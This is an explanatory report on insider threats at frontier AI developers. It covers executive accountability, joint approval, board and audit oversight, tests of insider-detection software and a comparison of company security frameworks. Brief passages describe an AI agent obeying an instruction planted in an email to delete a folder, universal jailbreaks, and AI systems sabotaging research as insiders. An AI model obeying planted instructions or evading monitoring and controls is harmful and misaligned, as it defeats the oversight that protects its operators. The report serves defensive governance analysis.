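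The evidence on means applies equally to everyone. If an internal model gives almost no more help with a cyberattack than public models do, it gives an executive no more help than an engineer. The evidence on motive and opportunity is weaker for executives. Delaney and colleagues would count thorough vetting and few flagged individuals as signs of safety. But a company may never have vetted its founder, and a programme that never examines executives will flag none of them. Tight access controls are also weak evidence that a company is safe from someone who can order them changed.

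Two of their reporting standards could help. Developers should present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain why they left out any evidence on the list. But executives are not on the list, so a developer would not have to explain leaving them out. A regulator could fix this by requesting a separate argument covering the people who can grant exceptions or control the monitoring, including outside directors and large investors who are neither employees nor contractors.

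### Approvers outside the chain of command

One test of an approver's independence is whether the requester can affect their pay, promotion or dismissal. A manager in another department may be independent of an engineer who makes a request, but nobody on the ordinary staff is independent of the chief executive, so at least one approver of the chief executive's requests has to be a director or an outsider.

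RAND's rule for copying a whole model requires several approvers, including a key executive. This is a strong safeguard against a junior employee, but a much weaker one if the executive wants the copy and the other approvers are the executive's subordinates. Adding one approver whom the executive cannot dismiss would restore much of the protection.

Distant approvers are slower and know less about the work. They may approve what they do not understand, or refuse it to be safe. If each approver refuses one in 20 proper requests, requiring two approvals would let through about 90% of proper requests, and requiring three about 86%. A company would therefore probably reserve outside approval for a few actions, such as copying the weights, giving someone an unrestricted model or changing what the monitoring system records.

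A company can let a senior person shut down a model or close an account alone, because colleagues can reverse the decision later. This gives executives the discretion they may say they need in most emergencies, which call for someone to stop something. The company can still require independent approval to copy weights, remove safety filters or widen access. It should also require approval to switch off monitoring, even though that also stops something.

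Some emergencies require a risky action, such as moving the weights out of a failing data centre. RAND would allow no override of joint approval for changes to sensitive code, and applying the same rule to moving weights might leave a company without its model for several hours. Keeping independent approvers on call would shorten the delay. A company might instead allow the action and review it afterwards, which is reasonable for granting temporary access, but a review cannot bring back a copy of the weights that has already left.

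### Records that the board can read

If the security chief reports to the chief executive, the board needs access to the records that does not depend on either of them. It could have its own read-only access or receive reports directly from an auditor. The auditor could also detect later changes by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that no longer matches the log if anyone alters even one entry. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents. But it cannot show that someone turned off the recording beforehand, so the board also needs to know about gaps in the log and changes to what the system records.

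Directors cannot read millions of log entries, and a summary prepared by management may omit the important ones. The company can decide in advance which events go to the board automatically. These might include an exception to joint approval, an executive's use of an unrestricted model, the closure of an investigation into a senior person and the dismissal of an investigator. In most months, the list of reported events should be short enough to read in a few minutes.

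Access to these records makes directors more attractive targets for spies, and staff lose some privacy. A director who has received a warning also finds it harder to claim ignorance later, which helps accountability but may make some directors reluctant to ask for the records.

A stronger objection is that boards lack the time and expertise for this work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A board that meets once a quarter would have about one meeting per release. A period of internal use as short as the six weeks before the announcement of Mythos Preview could fall entirely between meetings. Automatic notices reduce the problem, and many questions about an executive's conduct are not technical. A director can ask who approved an exception, and whether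 that person could have refused, without understanding how a model works.

Even a well-informed board may lack the power to act. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and board chair, and he controls most of the shareholder votes. A report to the board about such an executive goes to directors whose positions may depend on that executive.

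### Internal audit

Most large listed companies have a unit that could examine these questions for the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes its place in the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk:

| Line | What it does | Who it might be at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Provides the products and has ultimate responsibility for managing their risks | Research, infrastructure and product teams |
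| Second | Supports the first line with expertise, and monitors and challenges it | Security, safety and compliance staff |
| Third | Gives the board independent assurance and advice | Internal audit |

The people who run an insider-threat programme usually belong to the second line. They can challenge a product manager, but they answer to senior management. Internal audit is outside that reporting line and takes no part in core operations. Schuett argues that internal audit could find ineffective controls, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

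Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, and one that finds audits of computer systems can improve information security. These studies do not show how well internal audit restrains a chief executive. Well-run companies may also be more likely to pay for good auditors, which would make the auditors look more effective than they are.

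Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that it depends on individual auditors' ability to spot ineffective practices, and that senior management can capture it. An auditor whose budget, pay or next job depends on the chief executive may avoid difficult findings. The board can reduce this risk by controlling those decisions itself, though this helps less in a company whose founder dominates the board.

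Gomez and colleagues extend Schuett's argument by comparing three kinds of audit. The ratings are their own judgements:

| What the auditors examine | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: dangerous capabilities and safety filters | Quickly | High | High |
| The systems around it: access controls, records, monitoring and protection of the weights | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
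| Governance: who decides, who oversees them and who can override a control | Slowly | Low | Low |

Governance audits are the most directly relevant to the accountability gap, and they are also rated the least disruptive. However, that rating covers only disruption to technical work, not resistance from executives whose decisions the auditors question. Governance audits also need some evidence from the systems, because overrides may happen every week even when a policy forbids them.

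Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks cover governance across the whole company, though they note that developers already commission outside tests of their models and hold security certificates.

### Outside auditors

An outside audit firm has less to fear from the chief executive than an employee does, though it may still want the company to hire it again. The board can reduce that pressure by choosing the firm and setting its fee. The audit's usefulness also depends on what the auditors are asked to check. Transformer reports that the audits Illinois will require from January 2028 will check whether developers follow their own safety plans, but not whether those plans are good. A company could therefore pass even if its plan exempted executives from monitoring.

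Using outside auditors also creates new insiders, who work for another company but may need to see security weaknesses, incident records or even the model itself. Gomez and colleagues find that fully outsourced audits raise fewer doubts about independence than in-house ones but expose more sensitive information. They favour a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and controls what each can see.

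How much confidential information an auditor needs to see depends on the task. Gomez and colleagues divide the information into four kinds: structural (such as organisation charts and policies), procedural (how the controls should work), operational (interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, code and tests). An auditor checking whether an executive obtained improper access needs some logs, but seldom the weights or the research methods. The company can also have auditors examine material in a "clean room", from which they can't remove it, and can limit how long their access lasts and how much they can see in a given time. The board must agree to these limits, because otherwise an executive under investigation could cite security to withhold evidence.

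### Reporting a senior official to outside authorities

All of these remedies could fail if the executive controls the board. Staff would then need the outside route that RAND recommends for reporting illegitimate access by a senior official. In the United States, the obvious recipient for such reports is the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which investigates espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It can seek search warrants and question people whom no employee could challenge.

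Teaching staff whom to call costs the company little, but an employee who calls still risks retaliation, and a mistaken report could harm an innocent person and expose company secrets. Staff therefore need to know what counts as illegitimate access, and what they can tell investigators, before they have to decide whether to report.

The word "illegitimate" is hard to apply to someone with wide authority. An engineer who secretly copies a model's weights has clearly broken the rules. But a chief executive who approves a copy for a business partner may have acted within their authority, even if the decision was reckless. The FBI might then find no crime to investigate. Clear written limits on what executives may approve would make such cases easier to judge.

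The FBI is also a poor place to report concerns in one of Forethought's scenarios, in which government leaders themselves misuse AI. It belongs to the executive branch, and the president can dismiss its director. Staff who suspected that a company was secretly helping a president seize power would need to report to another branch of government, for example through a congressional committee. Such a committee can summon witnesses but cannot make criminal arrests.

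## Tests of software that looks for insiders in activity records

Nobody can read all the activity records of a company with thousands of employees, so insider-threat programmes use software to pick out employees for closer review. Researchers have tested such software for more than a decade, mostly on invented offenders.

### How activity monitoring works

Monitoring software collects records of logins, file access, emails, print jobs, websites and data transfers. A company may add door-badge records where the law allows. The largest published trial, PRODIGAL, used records from 5,500 people at a real company, with about 1,000 actions per person per day. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded it. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system turned those actions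 into more than 100 daily measures, such as the number of email attachments a person sent, the number of computers they logged on to and the share of their file activity that involved removable drives.

The software then compares each measure with what is normal for that person and for a peer group, such as people with the same job. An accountant who prints 300 pages at the end of the quarter may be far above their own average but close to the average for other accountants. In PRODIGAL's early tests, comparing a person's activity on one day with their activity on other days worked best.

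Finally, the software combines the comparisons into a score for each person, ranks everyone by score and refers those at the top to an investigator. A high score means only that the activity was unusual. To judge whether it was also improper, the investigator often needs information that isn't in the computer records, such as the person's current project and working hours.

Peer comparison is harder for senior people. A company has only one chief executive and one security chief, and their work may not resemble anyone else's.

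### The CERT datasets

Real insider cases are rare, and companies seldom share records of them. Researchers therefore rely heavily on synthetic datasets from CERT, the computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) explains that the difficulty of obtaining suitable data was holding back research, and discusses the benefits and limitations of synthetic data.

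Each dataset covers 18 months at an imaginary company. *Insight-LLM* (2025) gives these figures for two popular versions:

| Version | Employees | Malicious employees | Recorded actions | Malicious actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r4.2 | 1,000 | 70 (7%) | 32.8 million | 7,316 (0.02%) |
| r5.2 | 2,000 | 99 (5%) | 79.9 million | 10,306 (0.01%) |

*User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) calls r4.2 a "dense" dataset because it has so much malicious activity. Even r5.2 has about 3.3 offenders a year for every 100 employees. A company of 3,000 employees with one offender a year would have a hundredth of that rate.

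Researchers also choose how much normal activity to include in a test. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) kept malicious activity rare, with 33 malicious sequences and 17,429 normal ones. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of those normal sequences would raise 174 false alarms and at most 33 true ones. Other tests, including some of the most impressive, remove most of the normal activity first.

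High scores on CERT data may also depend on its designers' assumptions about office life. The designers invented the normal behaviour as well as the threats, as Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chimera*, which uses AI agents to simulate a company in more detail. Existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT data but 0.83 on *Chimera*'s, according to Flynt (2026) in *OrgForge-IT*. F1 combines the share of offences a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. *Chimera*'s data is also synthetic, so even the lower score may not predict the detectors' performance at a real company.

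### The PRODIGAL trial

PRODIGAL's test data was more realistic. A separate team led by CERT wrote fictional cases based on known ones, chose real employees whose work fitted the roles, and added invented malicious actions to those employees' records. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, by Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, describes this method. The detectors' developers learned what the other team had added only after producing their results.

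The planted offenders made up about 0.2% of users. In September 2012 there were 13 of them, active on 98 user-days (one user-day is one person's activity on one day). The table compares two of the detectors that Senator and colleagues tried that month.

| Detector | AUC | Planted user-days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General search for unusual combinations of activity | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
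| Search for a leader who recruits colleagues to steal information | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen planted user-day ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The general detector had a much higher AUC than the specialised one. But an investigator with time for 500 cases a month would have found only three planted user-days with the general detector, compared with 43 with the specialised one. The specialised detector did well because the planted theft resembled the one it was built to find. It ignored 33 of the planted user-days because they did not fit its assumptions.

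An investigator may need only one suspicious day to expose an offender. In October 2012, the CERT team planted records of two groups of three employees who conspired to steal information and start a rival company. Young, Memory and colleagues (2014) report in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that their best detector ranked the first user-day from each group 17th and 13th out of about 150,000. The conspirators stood out because their file activity surged over five days. The result is impressive because each group's planted actions made up only about 0.0003% of that month's records. However, the researchers could tell which detector was best only after seeing the answers, which a company would not have.

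They therefore combined many detectors into a single ranking. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) tested this combined ranking on 16 months of data with 54 planted cases of 28 kinds. Its monthly AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93, generally close to that of the month's best detector. It also usually outperformed detectors designed for particular kinds of offence. This is the strongest evidence that monitoring can find offences its designers did not anticipate.

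Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could not measure the software's true detection or false-alarm rate. The researchers treated all the real activity as innocent, so any genuine offender in the records would have counted as a false alarm. The results also depended on what the CERT team planted. For example, a detector that looked for unusual web use performed poorly in the first two months because the planted offenders made little use of the web.

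The system was also slow. The longest run times for each stage of processing one month's data added up to 20 days, including ten for loading records. Today's computers are much faster, but a monthly ranking would still come too late to stop someone from copying a model. At best it could help investigators identify who did it.

### Detectors that use language models

Language models can read many kinds of record and explain why an action looks suspicious. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report some of the best results on CERT data in *RedChronos*. Their system detected 98.7% of malicious records in r4.2 and wrongly flagged 2.2% of normal ones. In r5.2, it detected 99.3% and wrongly flagged 1.9%.

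These figures look much less impressive at full scale. Following earlier studies, Li and colleagues limited the normal records in each test to fewer than 20,000, but r4.2 contains almost 33 million. If the system wrongly flagged 2.2% of those, it would raise about 720,000 false alarms and about 7,200 true ones, or roughly 100 false alarms for each true one. The researchers also used 4,000 records from r4.2 to improve the instructions they gave the models, which may have raised the score on that dataset.

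Results depend heavily on the choice of model. With the same instructions, a 32-billion-weight version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged 1.9% of normal records in r5.2 but 16.3% in r4.2. Meta's Llama 3.3 caught 99% of the malicious records in r4.2 but flagged 64% of the normal ones. A company would therefore need to test a model on its own records before relying on it.

Li and colleagues also installed their system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, where they say it reduced the number of records that security staff had to review by about 90%. That is a benefit, but they do not say how many offenders the system found or missed there.

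*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) splits threat detection between two models. The first reads ten actions at a time and scores them for 17 warning signs, such as work outside normal hours or unusual use of removable drives. The second reads a series of these scores and decides which groups of actions are malicious.

Their best version found 94% of the malicious groups in r5.2, and 49% of its alarms were correct. But 46% of the groups in the test were malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would have been right 46% of the time. The published figures imply that the system wrongly flagged about 86% of the normal groups:

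```
malicious groups found:  4,410 x 94.47%          = about 4,166
all alarms:              4,166 / 48.55%          = about 8,581
false alarms:            8,581 - 4,166           = about 4,415
share of normal groups:  4,415 / 5,161           = about 86%
```

The test was unusually hard because the normal groups came from the same offenders' records, just before and after their offences. Alghamdi and colleagues do not claim a false-alarm rate for everyday use, and they warn that a smaller share of alarms would be correct when most activity is innocent. They used small models that anyone can download. Frontier models may do considerably better, but neither this test nor *RedChronos* included today's best ones.

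Flynt compared ten language models on a simulated company with three insiders: one careless, one disgruntled and one malicious. Some models with equally accurate final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how often they raised false alarms about ordinary activity. The test had too few insiders to rank the models precisely, but it shows that accuracy scores can leave out most of an investigator's workload.

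### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when offenders are rare. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and one offender a year, and its software catches 90% of offenders but wrongly flags 1% of staff each month.

```
false alarms:  3,000 staff x 12 months x 1%  = 360 a year
true alarms:   1 offender x 90%              = 0.9 a year
share of alarms that are true:  0.9 / 360.9  = about 1 in 400
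```

A frontier developer could investigate 360 alarms a year. At four hours each, they would take 1,440 hours, somewhat less than one full-time employee works in a year. The greater danger is that an investigator who has cleared hundreds of innocent employees will also clear the real insider.

The company can improve these odds in several ways. The table assumes that the offender wants to copy the weights, which only 150 employees can access.

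| What the company does | False alarms a year | Offenders caught a year | False alarms per offender caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors all 3,000 staff | 360 | 0.9 | 400 |
| Monitors only the 150 who can reach the weights | 18 | 0.9 | 20 |
| Also makes legitimate copying so rare that false alarms fall to 0.1% a month | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Monitors all 3,000, but requires a second warning sign | 18 | 0.72 | 25 |

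Monitoring fewer people improves the ratio only if the offender is among them. It is reasonable to assume this for weights, but not for research methods, which many more employees know. If the offender could be any of the 3,000, watching only 150 of them would remove 95% of the false alarms but also miss the same share of offenders.

Restricting what people may do makes improper actions easier to recognise. An unapproved copy of model weights would stand out under RAND's approval rule, but would look normal where researchers copy weights freely.

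The last row of the table assumes that the second sign is present for 80% of detected offenders and 5% of falsely flagged staff, independently of the first. PRODIGAL provides some evidence that combining signals works. When Senator and colleagues removed the 29 measures that varied least, the general detector's AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793, so measures that looked weak individually were useful in combination. But requiring two signs can miss a whole class of insider. Flynt found that such a rule could not catch the careless employee, who had left passwords in code and showed no other warning sign.

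These figures are illustrative and may be optimistic. If a real offender appears only once in ten years, each ratio becomes ten times worse. None of the tests used a frontier developer's records, so they do not show what false-alarm rate such a developer should expect. It could be high, because AI researchers often move large files and run jobs overnight.

### What monitoring means for staff

If false alarms were spread randomly across employees in the example above, each innocent employee would have an 11% chance of at least one in a year and a 45% chance over five years. In practice, false alarms would probably fall repeatedly on people with unusual jobs, such as the engineers who move weights between data centres. Those employees might reasonably resent being flagged, and a security team especially needs their cooperation.

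The detection tests measured what the software found, not whether people who knew about the monitoring behaved better, felt more stress or trusted their employer less. Monitoring could deter some offences, but it could also make staff reluctant to report a superior. An anonymous hotline offers little protection if the superior can read activity records that show who opened its web page.

A company can reduce these harms by hiding a person's identity until an investigator has a reason to ask for it. PRODIGAL took a similar step when it replaced names with codes before researchers saw the data. The company could also keep records of visits to the reporting channel out of the monitoring system, or give control of them to someone outside management.

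### Who performed the action

An activity record usually shows which account was used, but that may not be enough to identify the person responsible. In one of Flynt's simulated attacks, attackers deceive an employee by phone and then log in to the employee's account. The better models identified the employee as a victim, while others detected the attack but attributed it to the employee.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, make this problem much more common. If an agent works through an employee's account, its actions and the employee's can look identical in the log. The employee may have asked for a suspicious action, the agent may have taken it on its own initiative, or an outsider may have caused it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches a mailbox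 and finds a message telling it to delete a project folder. If the agent obeys, the log may show only that the employee's account deleted the folder.

Agents also distort the baselines. An employee who used to open 40 files a day may have an agent that opens thousands overnight. The software could raise an alarm every night, or learn to treat that volume as normal and miss a real theft.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) found that most US government definitions of an insider still refer to a person or to personnel. The US military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff create on it may work with some of the military's most sensitive unclassified data. The paper recommends monitoring AI models continuously, as the government already does with people on its classified networks.

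A company can make actions easier to attribute by giving each agent its own account, with narrower permissions than the employee's and a record of who started the agent. Zhang and colleagues also propose logging the instructions an agent receives, the documents it retrieves and the output of the tools it uses. An investigator could often use these records to trace an action to an employee's request or a planted message. But at an AI developer, the logs would contain research secrets and private conversations, so the security staff who can read them would have access to more sensitive information than most of the people they monitor.

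## What AI companies say they do

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test their models for and how they plan to respond. These began as voluntary promises, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how they became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The frameworks are mostly about the models and usually give only a few lines to oversight of staff.

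### Five companies compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's main document is the second version of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025). The company described the security of its research systems in more technical detail in June 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) contain much less about staff. The table reflects the documents at those dates.

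| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | On request, from approved devices | Only what a job requires | Set by a RAND level, from SL2 to SL4 | A core team or a few experts, for riskier models | Protection from non-state thieves; no staff rules |
| Joint approval | Yes | Yes, for storage that holds weights | Not listed, but part of RAND's SL3 | Not stated | Not stated |
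| Data limits | Cap on the transfer rate | Connections only to approved destinations | Not listed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Screening and monitoring of staff | Central monitoring; no published screening rules | Continuous monitoring and an insider-risk programme | Not listed, but part of RAND's SL3 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who may report a breach | Staff, by name or anonymously | Employees and contractors | No route in the framework | No route in the framework | Employees |
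| Who receives the report | The officer in charge of the policy, another executive or, in some cases, a director | Managers, legal staff or a hotline | Not stated | Not stated | Government agencies, for imminent threats to public safety |
| Who may accept a risk or make an exception | Chief executive and policy officer; the board approves changes to the policy | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies | Senior leaders | Not stated |

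A company marked "Not stated" may still have the control. Google, for example, had a large security department long before it wrote a framework. But outsiders cannot hold a company to a commitment it has not made. The last row mainly covers who may go ahead with a model despite a risk. The documents contain very little on who may waive a control for a particular person, which matters more for the accountability gap.

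Google DeepMind names a RAND security level (SL) for each dangerous capability instead of listing its controls. It recommends SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Readers can look up what each level involves, but RAND's measures against insiders only begin at SL3, so many dangerous models could meet Google DeepMind's recommendation without them.

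OpenAI says it restricts data to approved destinations, and Anthropic says it caps how fast data can leave. Restricting destinations also protects small files such as source code, and a cap still helps if someone misuses an approved destination. Either company may use both measures without having said so.

OpenAI's framework also requires extra security during development for models that have reached or will probably reach its "Critical" capability level, even if the company never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) supports the principle but notes that some internal models may never undergo the evaluation that would place them at that level, and that others may be more dangerous than the public model without reaching it. A helpful-only version of a released model could fall into either group.

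In its framework, Meta promises protection against theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. That qualification would make it hard to show that Meta had broken its promise.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic activated its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model would give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The security part of the standard, which Anthropic said involved more than 100 controls, is meant to keep the company highly protected against most attempts to steal the model's weights. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own label and not equivalent to RAND's SL3.

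In 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems, and that staff instead ask a colleague to approve access for a limited time. In October 2024, the company published a non-binding list of planned controls, which is still on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). The list included decoy weights, separate compartments for sensitive information, a programme to encourage staff to report insider risks, and tests in which outside specialists imitate an insider.

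Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes ten controls then in use. These matter most for insiders:

| Control | How it works | Effect on an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Joint approval | A second employee must approve a request for access to the weights | Makes it harder for one person to act alone |
| Outgoing-data limit | The network restricts how fast data can leave sensitive systems | Makes copying several terabytes slower and easier to notice |
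| Storage restrictions | The cloud system blocks attempts to save weights outside the protected area | Stops careless copies as well as deliberate ones |
| Approved devices and software | Only company-managed devices can log in to systems that hold weights, and only approved programs run on staff computers | Keeps personal equipment away from the weights |
| Short sessions | Accounts with special privileges must log in again every hour | Mainly limits the use of a stolen login, not misuse by its owner |
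| Central monitoring | Software collects records from across the company and flags anomalies | Can reveal unusual activity, if someone investigates it |

Most of these measures match RAND's recommendations, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts the restriction on software as an SL4 measure. However, Anthropic enforces its data limit in the network, while RAND's SL4 design builds the limit into hardware.

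The description leaves out much of what an outsider would need to judge the controls. It does not give the size of the data limit or say how many people may request access. For public safety reasons, Anthropic removed part of the passage on joint approval, so a reader cannot tell who approves a request from an executive. Neither the 2024 list nor the 2026 one mentions background checks, which RAND calls for at SL3. The appendix on weight security gives no test results. Anthropic may have satisfactory answers to these questions, but the public cannot verify them.

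### The insiders that ASL-3 excludes

ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated insiders", which the February report defines as insiders who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Because the definition depends on access, not on skill, the standard covers a highly skilled engineer without such access but excludes an administrator who can request it, even one who knows little about theft.

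The excluded group still faces controls such as joint approval, which applies to the people who can request access. Because of the exclusion, Anthropic does not claim to be highly protected if one of them tries to steal the weights. RAND designed SL3 to withstand insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working under the influence of a government. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It came eight days before the company announced that it was applying the standard, which raises the suspicion that Anthropic weakened the standard so that it could meet it.

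Anthropic gave a different explanation. ASL-3 addresses the danger that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to make weapons. The company argued that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safety filters on almost any request, than through theft of the weights. It added that the employees who might be capable of theft were too few to change the risk significantly. Its other main concern at the time was that an AI system might sabotage research inside the company, which generally does not require stealing the weights.

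The argument about jailbreaks is a reasonable way to set priorities, because anyone with an account can attempt one. But it understates what could follow a theft. An insider who published the weights would give many people a model whose safeguards they could remove, and Anthropic could not fix that the way it can fix a jailbreak. Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely but not less harmful. The explanation is also about weapons that amateurs might build, so it offers little reassurance about a rival company or a government that wants the model for its own purposes.

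### The dispute over cloud providers

Anthropic's models run in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres as well as through its own service. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. While that version was in force, an outside critic argued publicly that using these data centres probably put Anthropic in breach of it, because an espionage team at a cloud provider could, with an executive's support, have almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold Claude's weights.

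An Anthropic employee disagreed, and much of the argument turned on who counts as an insider:

| Reading of "sophisticated insider" | Who falls outside the standard | What Anthropic still has to protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff who can reach systems that process weights | A group within the company | Everyone at the cloud providers |
| Anyone authorised to access the weights, wherever they work | That group, and some people at the providers | Provider staff without authorisation |
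| Anyone who can reach a machine that processes weights | Potentially thousands of people at several companies | Far fewer people at the providers |

The critic defended the first reading and said that others who had read the policy understood it the same way. The employee meant the second, under which the standard still covers staff who can walk up to a machine but are not authorized to access the weights. The employee's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such staff. The employee said they did not know every detail of how the company had checked its partners' security, or why the definition referred to systems that process weights instead of the weights themselves, and offered to push for clearer wording.

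The critic guessed that the policy might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people on its broadest reading, whereas its readers would expect 50 to 100. If these guesses are right, the interpretation of a few words could change the number of people covered by a factor of at least 20.

The other disagreement was about what cloud staff can do. A defender of the providers pointed out that they design their systems so that even the most privileged operators can't read a customer's data. Amazon's system, for example, has no administrator account that can bypass this, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. The critic answered that such designs do not yet withstand a skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware. This answer has some support, since the SL5 Task Force observed that makers of current chips do not claim to protect against physical attack.

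Another participant thought the scenario far-fetched, because a provider caught stealing from its own customer would face criminal charges and lose far more than it could gain. The critic agreed that an attempt was unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think it worth the risk within a year. But the policy promised protection against that kind of attacker, whether or not an attempt was likely.

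The critic was right that the wording was unclear, and the employee's own uncertainty about it supports this. The charge of a breach is unproven because it depends on how well the providers' systems would resist their own staff, which no public test has settled. The definition in the February 2026 report kept the phrase "systems that process model weights" and did not explain whether a cloud provider's employees can be insiders.

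### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI, the original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

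Anthropic's new policy is more ambitious about insiders than the previous one, but less binding. It recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require rules on internal use, backed by compartmentalization, controls or monitoring that restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Few company documents address the accountability gap so directly. But this is a recommendation for the industry as a whole, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally.

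The recommendation also applies only once AI can replace all of a company's researchers at a competitive cost or has dramatically accelerated AI progress, but a chief executive can misuse an unrestricted model before then. Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems will reach that threshold as soon as early 2027.

Anthropic aims to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything" by 1 January 2027. It would keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Anthropic describes such targets as public goals it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments. Such central records could make it much harder for a senior person to act unseen, provided that alerts about an executive reach someone the executive does not control.

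In May 2026 Anthropic postponed a study of isolated networks because it doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow down work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). It had put off the matching physical security in favour of other work. Anthropic also has a wider programme to strengthen internal systems, and aims to complete "a strong majority" of the listed improvements by July 2027. The list is not fully public.

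Version 3.4 also affects who can act as a witness, because Anthropic no longer has to share its complete Risk Reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. It must share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Two hundred people is still a large group, but the report does not describe how Anthropic chooses them, and a manager who controlled the list could leave out likely critics.

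### Who hears about a breach

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's policy and is also one of the people who receive reports that the company has broken it. The officer and the chief executive decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards. Its explicit approval is needed only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers already pose similar risks.

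The officer could therefore receive a complaint about their own decision. Anthropic has tried to deal with this conflict in several ways:

- Staff can report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, with or without giving their name.
- If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.
- The board receives an update every quarter on all reports, including those that the company could not substantiate.
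- The company must tell the board promptly about any substantiated breach that poses a material safety risk.

The policy has no equivalent rule for a report about the chief executive. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the board, and so does his sister, Daniela Amodei, the company's president. A complaint sent to "a member of the board" might therefore not reach someone independent of both. Anthropic could close this gap by naming an outside director as the recipient. The quarterly updates help, but they give the conclusions of the company's own investigators.

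Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation if they make a report, and not to use contracts that stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. A separate document sets out the reporting procedure. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, found that the first published version covered suspected breaches of the RSP but not other misconduct or violations of law, which Anthropic handled under policies that were not yet public. Anonymous reports go through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which could help an employee who has noticed something odd but is not ready to accuse anyone.

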